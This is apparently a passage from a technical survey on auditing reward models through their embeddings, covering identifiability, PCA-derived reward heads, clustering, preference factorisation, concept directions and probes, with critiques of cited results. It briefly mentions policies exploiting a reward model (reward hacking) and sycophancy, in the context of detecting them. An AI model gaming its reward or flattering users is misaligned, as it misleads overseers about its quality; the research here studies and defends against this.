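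Ideal-point models with ordinary Euclidean distance leave less of the geometry arbitrary. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the responses and the ideal points together preserves every distance, but stretching one coordinate does not. If the model also learns the distance matrix M, the geometry is again arbitrary up to any invertible linear map, because M can change to compensate.

Contrastive models that take inner products between the outputs of two separate networks have the same freedom as a scalar head. An invertible matrix A can act on one side if A⁻ᵀ acts on the other. If a single network produces both vectors, the same matrix must act on both, so only rotations and reflections are possible.

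### One output fixes less than thousands do

Language modelling constrains hidden states more tightly than preference training does. A language model scores each next token y after a text x by the inner product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the hidden state and g(y) is the token's vector. The log ratio of two tokens' probabilities is then (g(y_A) − g(y_B))·f(x). If two models give identical probabilities, these products agree for every pair of tokens. When the hidden state has M coordinates, M pairs of tokens whose vector differences are linearly independent give M equations. Solving them gives one model's hidden state as a fixed invertible matrix times the other's.

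*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) makes this argument and calls the property linear identifiability. When the set of outputs is fixed, the property requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, which a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens easily meets.

A preference label has two possible values, so the condition holds only for an embedding with one coordinate. When a scalar head reads a 4,096-coordinate embedding, the comparisons constrain only w·φ. For example, the embedding (quality, length) with weights (1, 0.5) gives the same rewards as (quality + 0.5 × length, number of commas) with weights (1, 0), but no matrix recovers the first embedding from the second. By the same reasoning, ArmoRM's 19 ratings can fix at most 19 dimensions up to a linear map. Any structure that an auditor finds in the other dimensions comes from elsewhere,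 most likely the language model from which the reward model was initialized.

Roeder and colleagues also tested how closely real networks match the theory. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that best align two sets of vectors and gives a correlation of 1 for a perfect match. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The final hidden states of different sizes matched much more closely than those in three earlier layers, as the theorem predicts. In a separate experiment on images, the match improved with more training data and with wider networks. A good match doesn't show whether the angles between vectors are the same, because the linear maps can stretch the vectors in any direction.

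### Choosing an inner product by meaning

Cosines and projections require an inner product, and ordinary training does not determine which one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes choosing one based on what the directions mean. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. For example, language (English or French) and gender (male or female) are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product makes the two directions in every such pair perpendicular to each other.

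To compute one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept says little about a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for instance, hardly helps to predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Since C changes along with the coordinates, the result is the same for every A. The derivation still leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, and the researchers set all of them to 1 without a principle for doing so.

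They tested the formula on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, with 27 concepts. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as the verb forms, formed visible groups. Moving a hidden state along the male-to-female direction raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the probability of "King" relative to "king". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that perpendicular directions appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and multiplying by C⁻¹ can add to the effect. The "queen" test is better evidence because it measures a change in the model's output.

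A reward model has no vocabulary of outputs, but an auditor can borrow the idea by taking C to be the covariance of the response embeddings. The counterpart of the cosine between w and a displacement δ is

w·δ / (√(wᵀCw) √(δᵀC⁻¹δ)),

where wᵀCw is the variance of the reward. In the worked example, if quality and length are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, this gives 0.45 for the length axis in both coordinate systems. But on a set of responses where length has a standard deviation of 10, it gives 0.98 for the same reward model. The number no longer depends on arbitrary coordinates. It depends on which responses the auditor collected, which is at least something the auditor can report and vary.

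### How far regularisation, normalisation and initialisation narrow the freedom

In practice, training does not pick coordinates at random. Regularisation penalises large weights, normalisation layers control the size of hidden states, and the reward model inherits most of its geometry from a pretrained language model. These constraints narrow the choice of coordinates, but none of them makes a cosine measure what the model values.

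The clearest results on regularisation come from recommender systems. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models that predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of two learned vectors. If training penalises only the size of the combined predictions, one can stretch a coordinate of the user vectors and shrink the same coordinate of the item vectors without changing the training loss. In one extreme case, a permitted scaling makes the cosine similarity between any two different items zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that the clusters looked very different under different scalings of the same trained model.

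When training penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, much as weight decay does in deep networks, the solution is unique up to rotation. Steck and colleagues caution that nobody has shown the resulting cosines to be the best measure of similarity. In the worked example, let quality and length be uncorrelated, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let training add a small penalty on the squared norm of w plus the average squared norm of the embeddings. If training can only stretch or shrink the two axes, the penalty is lowest where the cosine between length and w is 0.58. If it can apply any invertible map, the penalty pushes all the embeddings towards a single line, and the cosine between w and any edit that affects the reward approaches 1 or −1. The preferences are the same in both cases, so the value of the cosine comes from the penalty, which is a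 reason to doubt it as a measure of similarity.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem is using cosines on vectors trained for inner products. Normalising vectors to length 1 during training removes the free scaling, but normalising them afterwards is too late because training has already set an arbitrary scaling. (The proof overlooks special arrangements in which stretching one coordinate and shrinking another leaves every vector's length unchanged.) The argument supports using angles in models that train on normalised vectors, such as the General Preference Model.

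Scalar reward models differ, even when they contain a normalisation layer. Those built on Llama, including the Skywork model, divide the final hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Multiplying one gain by ten and dividing the matching weight in w by ten leaves the rewards unchanged, which is the stretch from the worked example. An auditor can remove this particular ambiguity by reading the hidden state before the gains are applied and multiplying each weight in w by the matching gain.

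When the comparisons don't determine every weight, the weights that gradient descent learns depend on the initialisation and on how the coordinates are scaled. Suppose the chosen answer in every training pair is one unit better and one unit longer than the rejected one, so the difference vector is always (1, 1). The comparisons then constrain only the sum of the two weights. If the embeddings stay fixed and w starts at zero, training adds multiples of (1, 1) to w, so quality and length get equal weight. If the length coordinate is multiplied by ten, the difference vector becomes (1, 10) and the weights grow in the ratio 1 to 10. One original unit of length also moves the embedding ten times as far, so it adds 100 times as much reward as one unit of quality.

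The inherited geometry can therefore influence which of several confounded traits a reward model learns to reward, so raw distances and angles help explain how the model came to reward a particular trait. But w·δ still measures what it learned to reward.

Yao and colleagues accept that an auditor usually has one particular network, and that the angles in its embeddings are facts about that network. The auditor can claim something more general only after showing that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs. Runs that start from the same language model are a weak test, because their shared initial coordinates may be the only reason they agree. Repeating the comparison with a different base model is a stronger test.

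### What comparisons leave open about the reward

Preference data does not fully determine the reward. Adding any amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves every comparison unchanged, as with the prompt term in DPO. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such shifts can still alter estimates of how much the reward relies on a feature. If a model scores all answers to coding prompts 3 points higher, and those answers are longer, a regression over all prompts will attribute part of the 3 points to length. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length first avoids this. Similarly, shifting the embeddings of all responses to one prompt by the same vector leaves their differences unchanged, so topic clusters in a plot of raw embeddings may be unrelated to preferences.

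Accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards, which affects training. Under the standard RLHF objective with penalty β, the trained policy's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(gap in reward / β). If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and both β and the gap are 0.1, the trained policy picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time when choosing between the two. Doubling every reward raises this to 88%. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies.

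In 2021, Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), a distance between reward functions designed to ignore differences that do not affect which policy is optimal. For single responses to prompts, the calculation amounts to subtracting each model's average reward for a prompt from its scores on that prompt, finding the correlation ρ between the two models' results, and taking √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 when two rewards differ only by a positive scale factor and shifts that depend only on the prompt, and 1 when they are exactly opposed. EPIC uses only scores, so changing the basis of the embeddings does not affect it.

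The EPIC distance still depends on the responses used to compute it. If quality and length are uncorrelated and have equal spread, rewards that weight them (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a correlation of 0.8 and a distance of 0.32. When quality and length always rise together, the distance is 0. EPIC also ignores scale, so two rewards at distance 0 can lead to different policies when β is fixed, as in the example of the doubled rewards.

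Confounding is the more serious problem for an audit. If two features always occur together in the training pairs, as in the medicine example, the data cannot separate their effects. Lamparth and colleagues stress that a spurious feature can then be indistinguishable from one that matters and still distort the values that shape the policy.

Binary labels from enough Bradley–Terry comparisons determine the weights if the features are known and vary sufficiently independently. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, report that binary comparisons alone cannot recover an unfamiliar person's reward and that adding response times solves this. The failure in their proof comes from the fixed linear map that their one-layer model has to use to decode the comparisons, not from the binary labels.

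### Preferences that no scalar can represent

So far at least one reward function has fitted the comparisons, but there may be none when people disagree. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how the embedding affects this problem. Their example represents each of three responses with two bits, y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (0, 1) and y₃ = (1, 1). In the pooled data, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 2/3. Three equal groups of people could produce these probabilities if they ranked the responses y₁ > y₂ > y₃, y₂ > y₃ > y₁ and y₃ > y₁ > y₂.

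An embedding that keeps only the first bit cannot distinguish y₁ from y₃, so the two must get equal rewards and a predicted preference of 50%, when the true figure is 2/3. An embedding with both bits distinguishes all three responses, but a scalar reward still cannot reproduce the cycle, as with the three responses on the circle.

Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss, the loss above the minimum possible for a model that knows the pooled probabilities, is exactly the sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the embedding merges. The agreement cost comes from preferences that remain visible in the embedding but fit no scalar reward. As the embedding becomes finer, the embedding loss tends to shrink and the agreement cost tends to grow. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

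The two-bit example suggests a narrower reading of the tradeoff, because the second bit turns embedding loss into agreement cost without changing the total. With either embedding, the best reward function gives all three responses the same score, and the excess loss is about 0.057 per pair. More generally, if a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one made, a reward function on the finer embedding can ignore the extra detail, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Where the measured total does rise, the cause must be how the researchers fitted or estimated the rewards, or a finer embedding that loses some of the coarser one's distinctions.

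Equal scalar rewards for y₁, y₂ and y₃ could mean that people are indifferent between them or that they hold strong, conflicting views. An auditor can't tell which from w or the embeddings, but can from the original comparisons if the dataset includes all three pairs.

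## Looking for value dimensions without labels

An auditor can build a direction for hedging from labelled examples, but this method finds only values the auditor has already thought of. Several research groups have tried to derive directions from the preference data instead. Luo and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models.

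### Principal components as reward heads

The procedure has four steps:

1. A frozen network embeds both responses in every preference pair, and subtraction gives the difference vectors z.
2. PCA subtracts the mean from these vectors and computes the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix Σ, which are the directions that Σ stretches without turning.
3. Each eigenvector u becomes a reward head, which gives a response the score u·φ(x, y). PCA leaves the sign of u arbitrary, so −u is a head too.
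4. Labelled test pairs show which heads pick the preferred response for which attribute.

Names for attributes enter only in the last step. Luo and colleagues used 550,000 pairs, some with labels from people and some with labels from GPT models, and embedded them with two existing reward models, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM. They tested the 100 heads with the largest variance on RewardBench and on five attributes from the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) test set, where the better response depends on the criterion. For comparison, they trained a single head on the same pairs. The RPR results for Gemma-2B-RM, with heads numbered from 0, were:

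| Attribute | Accuracy of the trained head | Accuracy of the best component | Best component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and entertainment | 0.690 | 0.964 | 9 |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 9 and 26 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 | 34 |

Head 0 had the highest average accuracy of any component on both test sets. On RewardBench it scored 0.735, almost the same as the trained head's 0.733.

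### Why variance is not preference

PCA looks for variance, and it isn't obvious that variance has anything to do with preference. To connect them, Luo and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry objective with a penalty on large weights,

J(w) = E[log σ(w·z)] − λ‖w‖²,

where E is the average over pairs. Its gradient is E[(1 − σ(w·z)) z] − 2λw. When w·z is small, 1 − σ(w·z) is close to ½ + c(w·z) for some constant c. If the difference vectors average zero, the ½ contributes nothing, and setting the gradient to zero leaves

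cΣw = 2λw, or Σw = (2λ/c) w.

This is the equation for an eigenvector of Σ. Luo and colleagues describe the connection between preference learning and PCA as approximate.

The connection is weaker still because c, the slope of 1 − σ at zero, is −¼. The equation becomes Σw = −8λw. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0, a model that gives every response the same reward. Fixing the length of w at 1 rules out that solution and makes every eigenvector a stationary point, but the approximate objective is then highest for the eigenvector with the least variance.

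Centring is responsible, because the mean difference m = E[z] carries the preference. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z and leaves the product zzᵀ unchanged. Without centring, PCA would therefore find the same components if someone had assigned the labels by coin flip. With centring, the labels affect the covariance only through the mean that PCA removes. Keeping the mean in the approximate gradient gives a different solution,

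w = 2(S + 8λI)⁻¹m,

where S is the average of zzᵀ and I is the identity matrix. This w starts from the average advantage of the chosen responses and shrinks it most in the directions where pairs vary most.

Suppose chosen answers are better than rejected ones by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, but the difference in length within a pair has a standard deviation of 3. If the differences in quality and length are uncorrelated and normally distributed, the first principal component is length and the second is quality. The chosen answer is the longer one in half of the pairs and the better one in 98% of them.

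Head 0 did much better than length does in this example, probably because both networks were already reward models. Their earlier training would have spread responses along the original reward direction, so that much of the variance lay there. An auditor can test this explanation by correlating head 0's scores with the original rewards.

### Random directions also work

Choosing the best of 100 heads inflates its accuracy. The humour subset has about 84 pairs, so a head whose predictions were random would have an average accuracy of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.055, and the best of 100 such heads would reach about 0.64. Head 9's accuracy of 0.964 is far above that, so the embedding contains information that separates these pairs.

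Guessing is a weak baseline, however, because pairs chosen for one attribute resemble each other. If the preferred answers are all more playful, their difference vectors share a component. A random direction usually points somewhat towards or away from that component, so it gets most pairs right or most wrong, and reversing its sign swaps the right and wrong pairs. Suppose the squared length of the shared component is a quarter of the average squared length of the rest, and the rest is normally distributed and spread evenly over many dimensions. The best of 100 random directions would then get about 89% of the pairs right. Luo and colleagues did not report the best single random head for each attribute, the natural comparison for head 9.

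They did test random heads in a second experiment, which combines 100 heads to suit a new user. For the principal components, these were 50 components and their negatives. Each head gets a weight proportional to e^(−loss), where the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on five labelled pairs. The average accuracies on RPR were:

| Heads | Gemma-2B-RM | Llama3-8B-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained head, no adaptation | 0.714 | 0.844 |
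| Random heads, uniform weights | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| Random heads, Gaussian weights | 0.771 | 0.875 |
| Principal components | 0.900 | 0.931 |

On Gemma-2B-RM, the better set of random heads improved on the trained head by 72% as much as the components did. The components still had higher average accuracy than random heads in every comparison. The gap was larger with embeddings from Gemma-2-9B-it, a language model without reward training, where average accuracy was 0.796 for the components and 0.630 for random heads.

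The two kinds of random head should perform almost identically, because in thousands of dimensions, independent uniform and Gaussian coordinates centred on zero give practically the same spread of directions. But their performance differs, and the kind that does better on one model does worse on the other. This suggests that results depend heavily on the particular draw, or that the uniform weights were not centred on zero.

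The weighting rule helps explain why random heads work at all. When margins are small, a component and its negative together contribute in proportion to how far the component points along the average of the five difference vectors. These contributions add up to roughly that average, projected onto the space that the 50 components span. Any other 50 perpendicular axes spanning the same space would give the same combined head. The components' advantage is therefore evidence that they span a useful space, but not that any single axis is a value.

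The accuracies by attribute also give little support for reading each axis as a value. Head 9 is the most accurate on both humour and user-friendliness, and head 12 on both storytelling and creativity. In Llama3-8B-RM, head 37 is the most accurate on creativity and ties for first on humour. An informal or vivid style, or length, could explain all these results. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manually examine what each head represents. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) nonetheless describes the method as breaking preferences into "interpretable parts".

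Another problem for an audit is that each head is a new reward function, so its accuracy shows what the embedding encodes, not what the original model rewards. The trained head, for example, evidently made little use of the distinction that let head 9 do so well on humour.

### When the dataset supplies the meaning

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, got a clearer result from a single component. They used the utilitarianism part of the ETHICS dataset, which pairs roughly similar scenarios that differ in how pleasant they are. In one pair, someone eats either a sour apple or a laundry detergent pod. The first principal component of embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 ranked 73.9% of test pairs correctly. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6% after training on the whole labelled training set.

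Freire and colleagues used labels only to choose the component's sign and a threshold. But they point out that the dataset itself is a form of supervision, because its makers built it to isolate pleasantness. When scenarios differ mainly in one respect, the direction of greatest variation has a good chance of matching that difference. Such a match is not assured in a preference dataset that mixes code, conversation and refusals.

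The 73.9% figure is also one of the better results from 14 models and five ways of wording the input. Accuracy varied more between wordings when the researchers used few components, and in one model family the first component was sometimes less accurate in larger models. Running PCA on differences between scenarios, as Luo and colleagues later did with responses, helped only slightly. The best result, 81.8%, needed 300 components, so much of the relevant information lay outside the first component.

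Even a component from a narrowly chosen dataset can be a mixture. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examines components that separate sycophantic from independent answers in three language models. The researchers interpreted each of the top ten by computing which words it makes more likely. One end produced analytical words such as "rationale" and "formally". At the other end, words of agreement such as "indeed" appeared alongside fragments of programming code with no apparent connection to sycophancy.

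### Clusters of preferences

Clustering looks for groups of similar vectors instead of directions. The usual algorithm, k-means, places k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried it on 60 simulated raters whose groups they already knew. There were three equal groups, one preferring concise responses, one detailed and one technical. Each rater's vector was the average embedding of the responses they preferred, plus a number for response length.

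The clusters partly matched the groups. Their adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, was 0.443. The silhouette score, which approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, was only 0.199. These scores are modest given that the concise group preferred 20 to 35 words and the detailed group 60 to 90. But Gopinadh and colleagues had scaled all 385 coordinates to equal variance, so length contributed only 1/385 of the total variance. The embeddings also came from a general sentence encoder, not a reward model. Even so, training a separate reward model for each cluster raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%, which suggests that poorly separated clusters can be useful.

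Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, cluster the embeddings of reward models. For each of six properties, including harmlessness and verbosity, they compute cluster centres from labelled responses. They measure how far a new response lies from each centre, and take a small distance to mean that the reward relies on that property. That inference is invalid for a scalar head, because the reward can stay the same while the distances change. The distances may still help indicate how far to trust a reward. Using them this way improved a trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval by 5.2 points.

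The meaning of an unusual position also depends on how the reward model was trained. *InfoRM* (2024) describes a reward model whose training compresses the embedding to discard information irrelevant to preferences. Responses that exploited this model's reward appeared as outliers, a pattern that *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found on 15 datasets. In a standard reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of exploitation.

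### Factors shared between people

Knowing who made each comparison gives a method more to work with. Low-rank reward models assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared base rewards:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y),

where the weights λ belong to person i. In one such method, LoRe, the base rewards and everyone's weights are fitted together to Bradley–Terry comparisons, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes each base reward as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality.

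The comparisons alone do not produce such a tidy division. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) notes that its factors, like the embedding of a scalar head, are determined only up to an invertible matrix. The method penalises large weights, which makes training more stable but still allows any rotation.

Shenfeld and colleagues also checked whether their factors matched known traits. They simulated 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven opposing pairs, such as a taste for long or short responses. They scored responses along the principal components of the learned factors and asked GPT-4 to name each component from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The names included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resemble attributes in the simulation. They say they recovered some of the original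 axes, but not all. They repeated training with ten random seeds to compare accuracy, not to see whether the same factors came back.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same factors across runs in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their reward model adds up 1,024 factors with non-negative activations and weights, which training pushes towards zero. They argue that these constraints make the factors unique apart from their order and scale. The comparisons alone can't guarantee this, since there are endless ways to split one reward into non-negative parts. Any uniqueness has to come from the preference for sparse solutions and from the network.

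GPT-5 named each factor based on the responses that activated it most. Duan and colleagues sorted the names into seven families and looked for each family in the main model, two reruns, a model with a different base and one trained on different data. They report finding all seven families in all five models, but their table shows only four families in every model. Mathematical problem-solving, for instance, is missing from one rerun and from the model with a different base. Some factors also belong to several families. In one rerun, factor 823 appears under both refusing unsafe requests and complying with them, so it may respond to the topic of safety rather than to either behaviour.

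A name can also make a factor sound more desirable than it is. Duan and colleagues describe factor 343 as safety refusal, but the response that activates it most is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Since neither activations nor weights can be negative, the factor adds to the reward for that refusal.

### Experts with names that were tested

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) remark in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that what such components represent is "rarely examined". They study reward models that, like ArmoRM, combine several linear heads with weights that depend on the prompt. The heads, called experts, learn from binary preferences without attribute ratings, and a router network sets the weights.

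In a test with four known categories of prompt, a conventional model spread its weight almost evenly over the experts. Only 60.8% of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert belonged to that expert's assigned category. Adding loss terms that encourage sparse routing and differences between experts raised this to 84.8%, while preference accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. *MiCRo* (2025) introduced an earlier model of this kind and reported good results in adapting it to individual preferences, but its experts scored only 50.3% in Wang and colleagues' test.

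For a larger model trained on 700,000 pairs, a language model described each expert after reading 20 prompts. A second language model judged whether 200 new prompts fitted the description. The correlation between these judgements and the routing weights averaged 0.38 for the sparse model, 0.29 for the conventional one and 0.01 for a random baseline. The descriptions therefore partly predict how new prompts are routed, though far from fully.

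However, the descriptions show which prompts an expert is active on, not what it rewards. One expert's description is "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". That expert was 32 percentage points more accurate than the average expert on the prompts most strongly routed to it, but the description doesn't show whether it rewards correct reasoning, neat notation or length.

The sparse experts were also easier to recombine. With 50 examples per attribute from RPR, accuracy rose by 25.8 points for the sparse experts and 9.6 for the conventional model. ArmoRM, whose directions were named from the start, gained 0.6. A component's name and its usefulness for adaptation therefore need separate tests.

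### Checks before naming a component

A random baseline has to go through the same selection as the principal components. The auditor can choose the best of 100 components on half of the labelled pairs, score it on the other half, and repeat this for many sets of 100 random directions. As a second baseline, the auditor can randomly rotate the 50 leading components within the space they span. If the rotated axes score as well as the originals, the space is informative, but there is no reason to name the original axes rather than the rotated ones.

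To test a component's name, the auditor can give only that name to a person or a language model and ask which response in each new pair should score higher on the component. These predictions should be more accurate than predictions made from other components' names or from a simple label such as "longer". Pairs of similar length help to distinguish the named quality from length, and including ordinary pairs as well as extreme ones shows how much of the component's range the name covers.

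Comparing two random halves of the data is a weak test of whether components are stable. With 550,000 independent, normally distributed difference vectors, the standard error of a component's variance is only about 0.2%, so the halves will usually agree unless neighbouring components have nearly equal variance. Leaving out a whole source, such as the GPT-labelled pairs, or retraining the reward model with another seed or base model is a harder test. Vectors from different networks have no common coordinates, so the auditor should match components by correlating their scores on a fixed set of responses.

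The last check is to rescale the embedding and run PCA again, because the components depend on the embedding's coordinates, which are arbitrary. Luo and colleagues used a default that centres the difference vectors without rescaling their coordinates, while Freire and colleagues also gave every coordinate equal variance. An auditor can try both, and can also scale each difference vector to length 1 so that a few pairs with very large differences don't dominate. Full whitening gives every direction equal variance, so PCA can no longer rank them.

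## Testing whether a named value is rewarded

An auditor who already suspects that a reward model values something specific, such as hedging, can test for that value directly instead of having to interpret unlabeled components and clusters. The auditor averages the hidden states of responses that hedge, subtracts the average for matched responses that don't, and scales the difference to length 1. The result is the concept direction v, and the auditor computes its cosine with the reward direction w.

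In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built directions like this for five reward models. For hedging, they put the same answer into two templates, one that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and one that states the answer directly. For verbosity, they took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model expand them from an average of 171 words to an average of 477.

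*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a reason to prefer means over the weights of a trained classifier, which would also separate the two groups of responses. Some of those weights cancel noise, so the weights as a whole don't generally point along the difference between the groups.

### The cosine restates a reward gap

With a linear head, the reward of an average hidden state equals the average reward. If h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the average hidden states with and without the property, and r̄₊ and r̄₋ are the corresponding average rewards, then

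w·(h̄₊ − h̄₋) = r̄₊ − r̄₋.

The cosine is this gap divided by ‖w‖ ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖. It is positive exactly when the responses with the property score higher on average than those without it. An auditor could learn that by scoring the pairs, without inspecting any hidden states. The direction is still useful, because the auditor can measure it in new responses or add it to a hidden state. But the quality of the pairs limits how well the cosine can show that the model rewards the property.

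The result therefore depends heavily on how the auditor selects the pairs. Liu and colleagues built directions from pairs of sound and flawed answers, once using all the pairs and once using only those in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer. Averaged over eight reward models, the cosine with w was −0.05 for all pairs and +0.24 for the selected ones. They conclude that the selected pairs better isolate what the model rewards, but the cosine for those pairs had to be positive because the model scored the flawed answer higher in every one.

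The effect can be large enough to reverse the cosine's sign. In only 4 of 20 pairs, the Skywork model preferred a flawed answer that replaced plain wording with heavy legal jargon. Using only those four pairs changed the cosine from −0.315 to +0.347. This selection suits Liu and colleagues' goal of finding and correcting the model's mistakes, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model rewards jargon in general should use all 20 pairs.

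### What probes measure

A probe shows whether the hidden states encode a property, without using w. In November 2025, Huo and colleagues built MRMBench, a benchmark for reward models based on such probes. It covers six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses graded by how harmful they are, and the rest come from HelpSteer. The easy version uses two classes, such as succinct and verbose, and the hard version uses three.

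For each dimension, the researchers freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier on its final hidden states. They train the classifier in one pass through roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and score it by its accuracy on about 1,000 others. A General Preference Model based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. The method works on this type of model even though it has no single reward direction to compare with a concept.

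The language model it was built on averaged 75.2% on the easy version. The paper's tables list this baseline as having no preference training, but the main text calls the baselines trained reward models. If the tables are right, these properties are almost as accessible in a network that has never produced a reward as they are in a reward model.

The accuracies also need a better baseline than zero. Of the 35 models in the full results, 11 score exactly 90.9% on complexity. Two unrelated reward models, built on Gemma 2B and OpenLLaMA 3B, have nearly identical scores on all six dimensions:

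| Dimension | Gemma 2B reward model | OpenLLaMA 3B reward model | General Preference Model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 54.5 | 90.9 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.1 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 74.5 | 72.6 |
| Coherence | 72.5 | 72.7 | 69.9 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

This is probably because these probes give almost every response the more common label. In the training data, 87% of responses are labeled basic in the complexity task, and 75% are labeled succinct in the verbosity task. A probe that always gave the more common label would average about 74%. The General Preference Model's advantage over such a probe comes entirely from harmlessness.

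Its hidden states may still have the other five properties, since one pass of training may be too little for the probe to find them. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) also points out that a linear probe can fail on a linear representation and succeed on one that is mostly not linear. Balanced test classes and longer probe training would make the scores easier to interpret.

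Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how good a reward model is for training. They trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, and used each one to train a policy. On every dimension, probe accuracy and the policy's win rate had a correlation above 0.8. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.34 for accuracy on RewardBench and 0.78 for RM-Bench, another benchmark of preference pairs. With only ten models, the 95% interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.59 to 0.97.

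The result suggests that probing is a useful test of overall quality that takes little compute. However, more data or a larger base model could improve both the probes and the policies, without either causing the other. The correlation also doesn't show whether the reward model rewards or penalizes a value. A probe for verbosity can be equally accurate in either case. In this experiment, the researchers instructed the judge to pick the more concise answer as the winner on verbosity.

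Huo and colleagues raised the win rate by 5.2 points by discarding, during policy training, every response that lay more than 140 units from all the cluster centres. When they discarded the same number of responses at random, the win rate was 3 points lower than with ordinary training. Distance therefore probably identifies less trustworthy rewards, though it doesn't identify the dimension behind a reward.

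### Six concepts in two reward models

Nadaf compares concept directions with w directly. The reward-lens library includes contrast pairs for six concepts and reports two numbers for each. The first is the cosine between the concept direction and w. The second, the slope, comes from an intervention that adds αv to the hidden state of the final token, for six values of α between −2 and 2, and measures how much the reward changes per unit of α. The last column for each model below divides the slope by the cosine:

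| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.102 |
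| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.079 |

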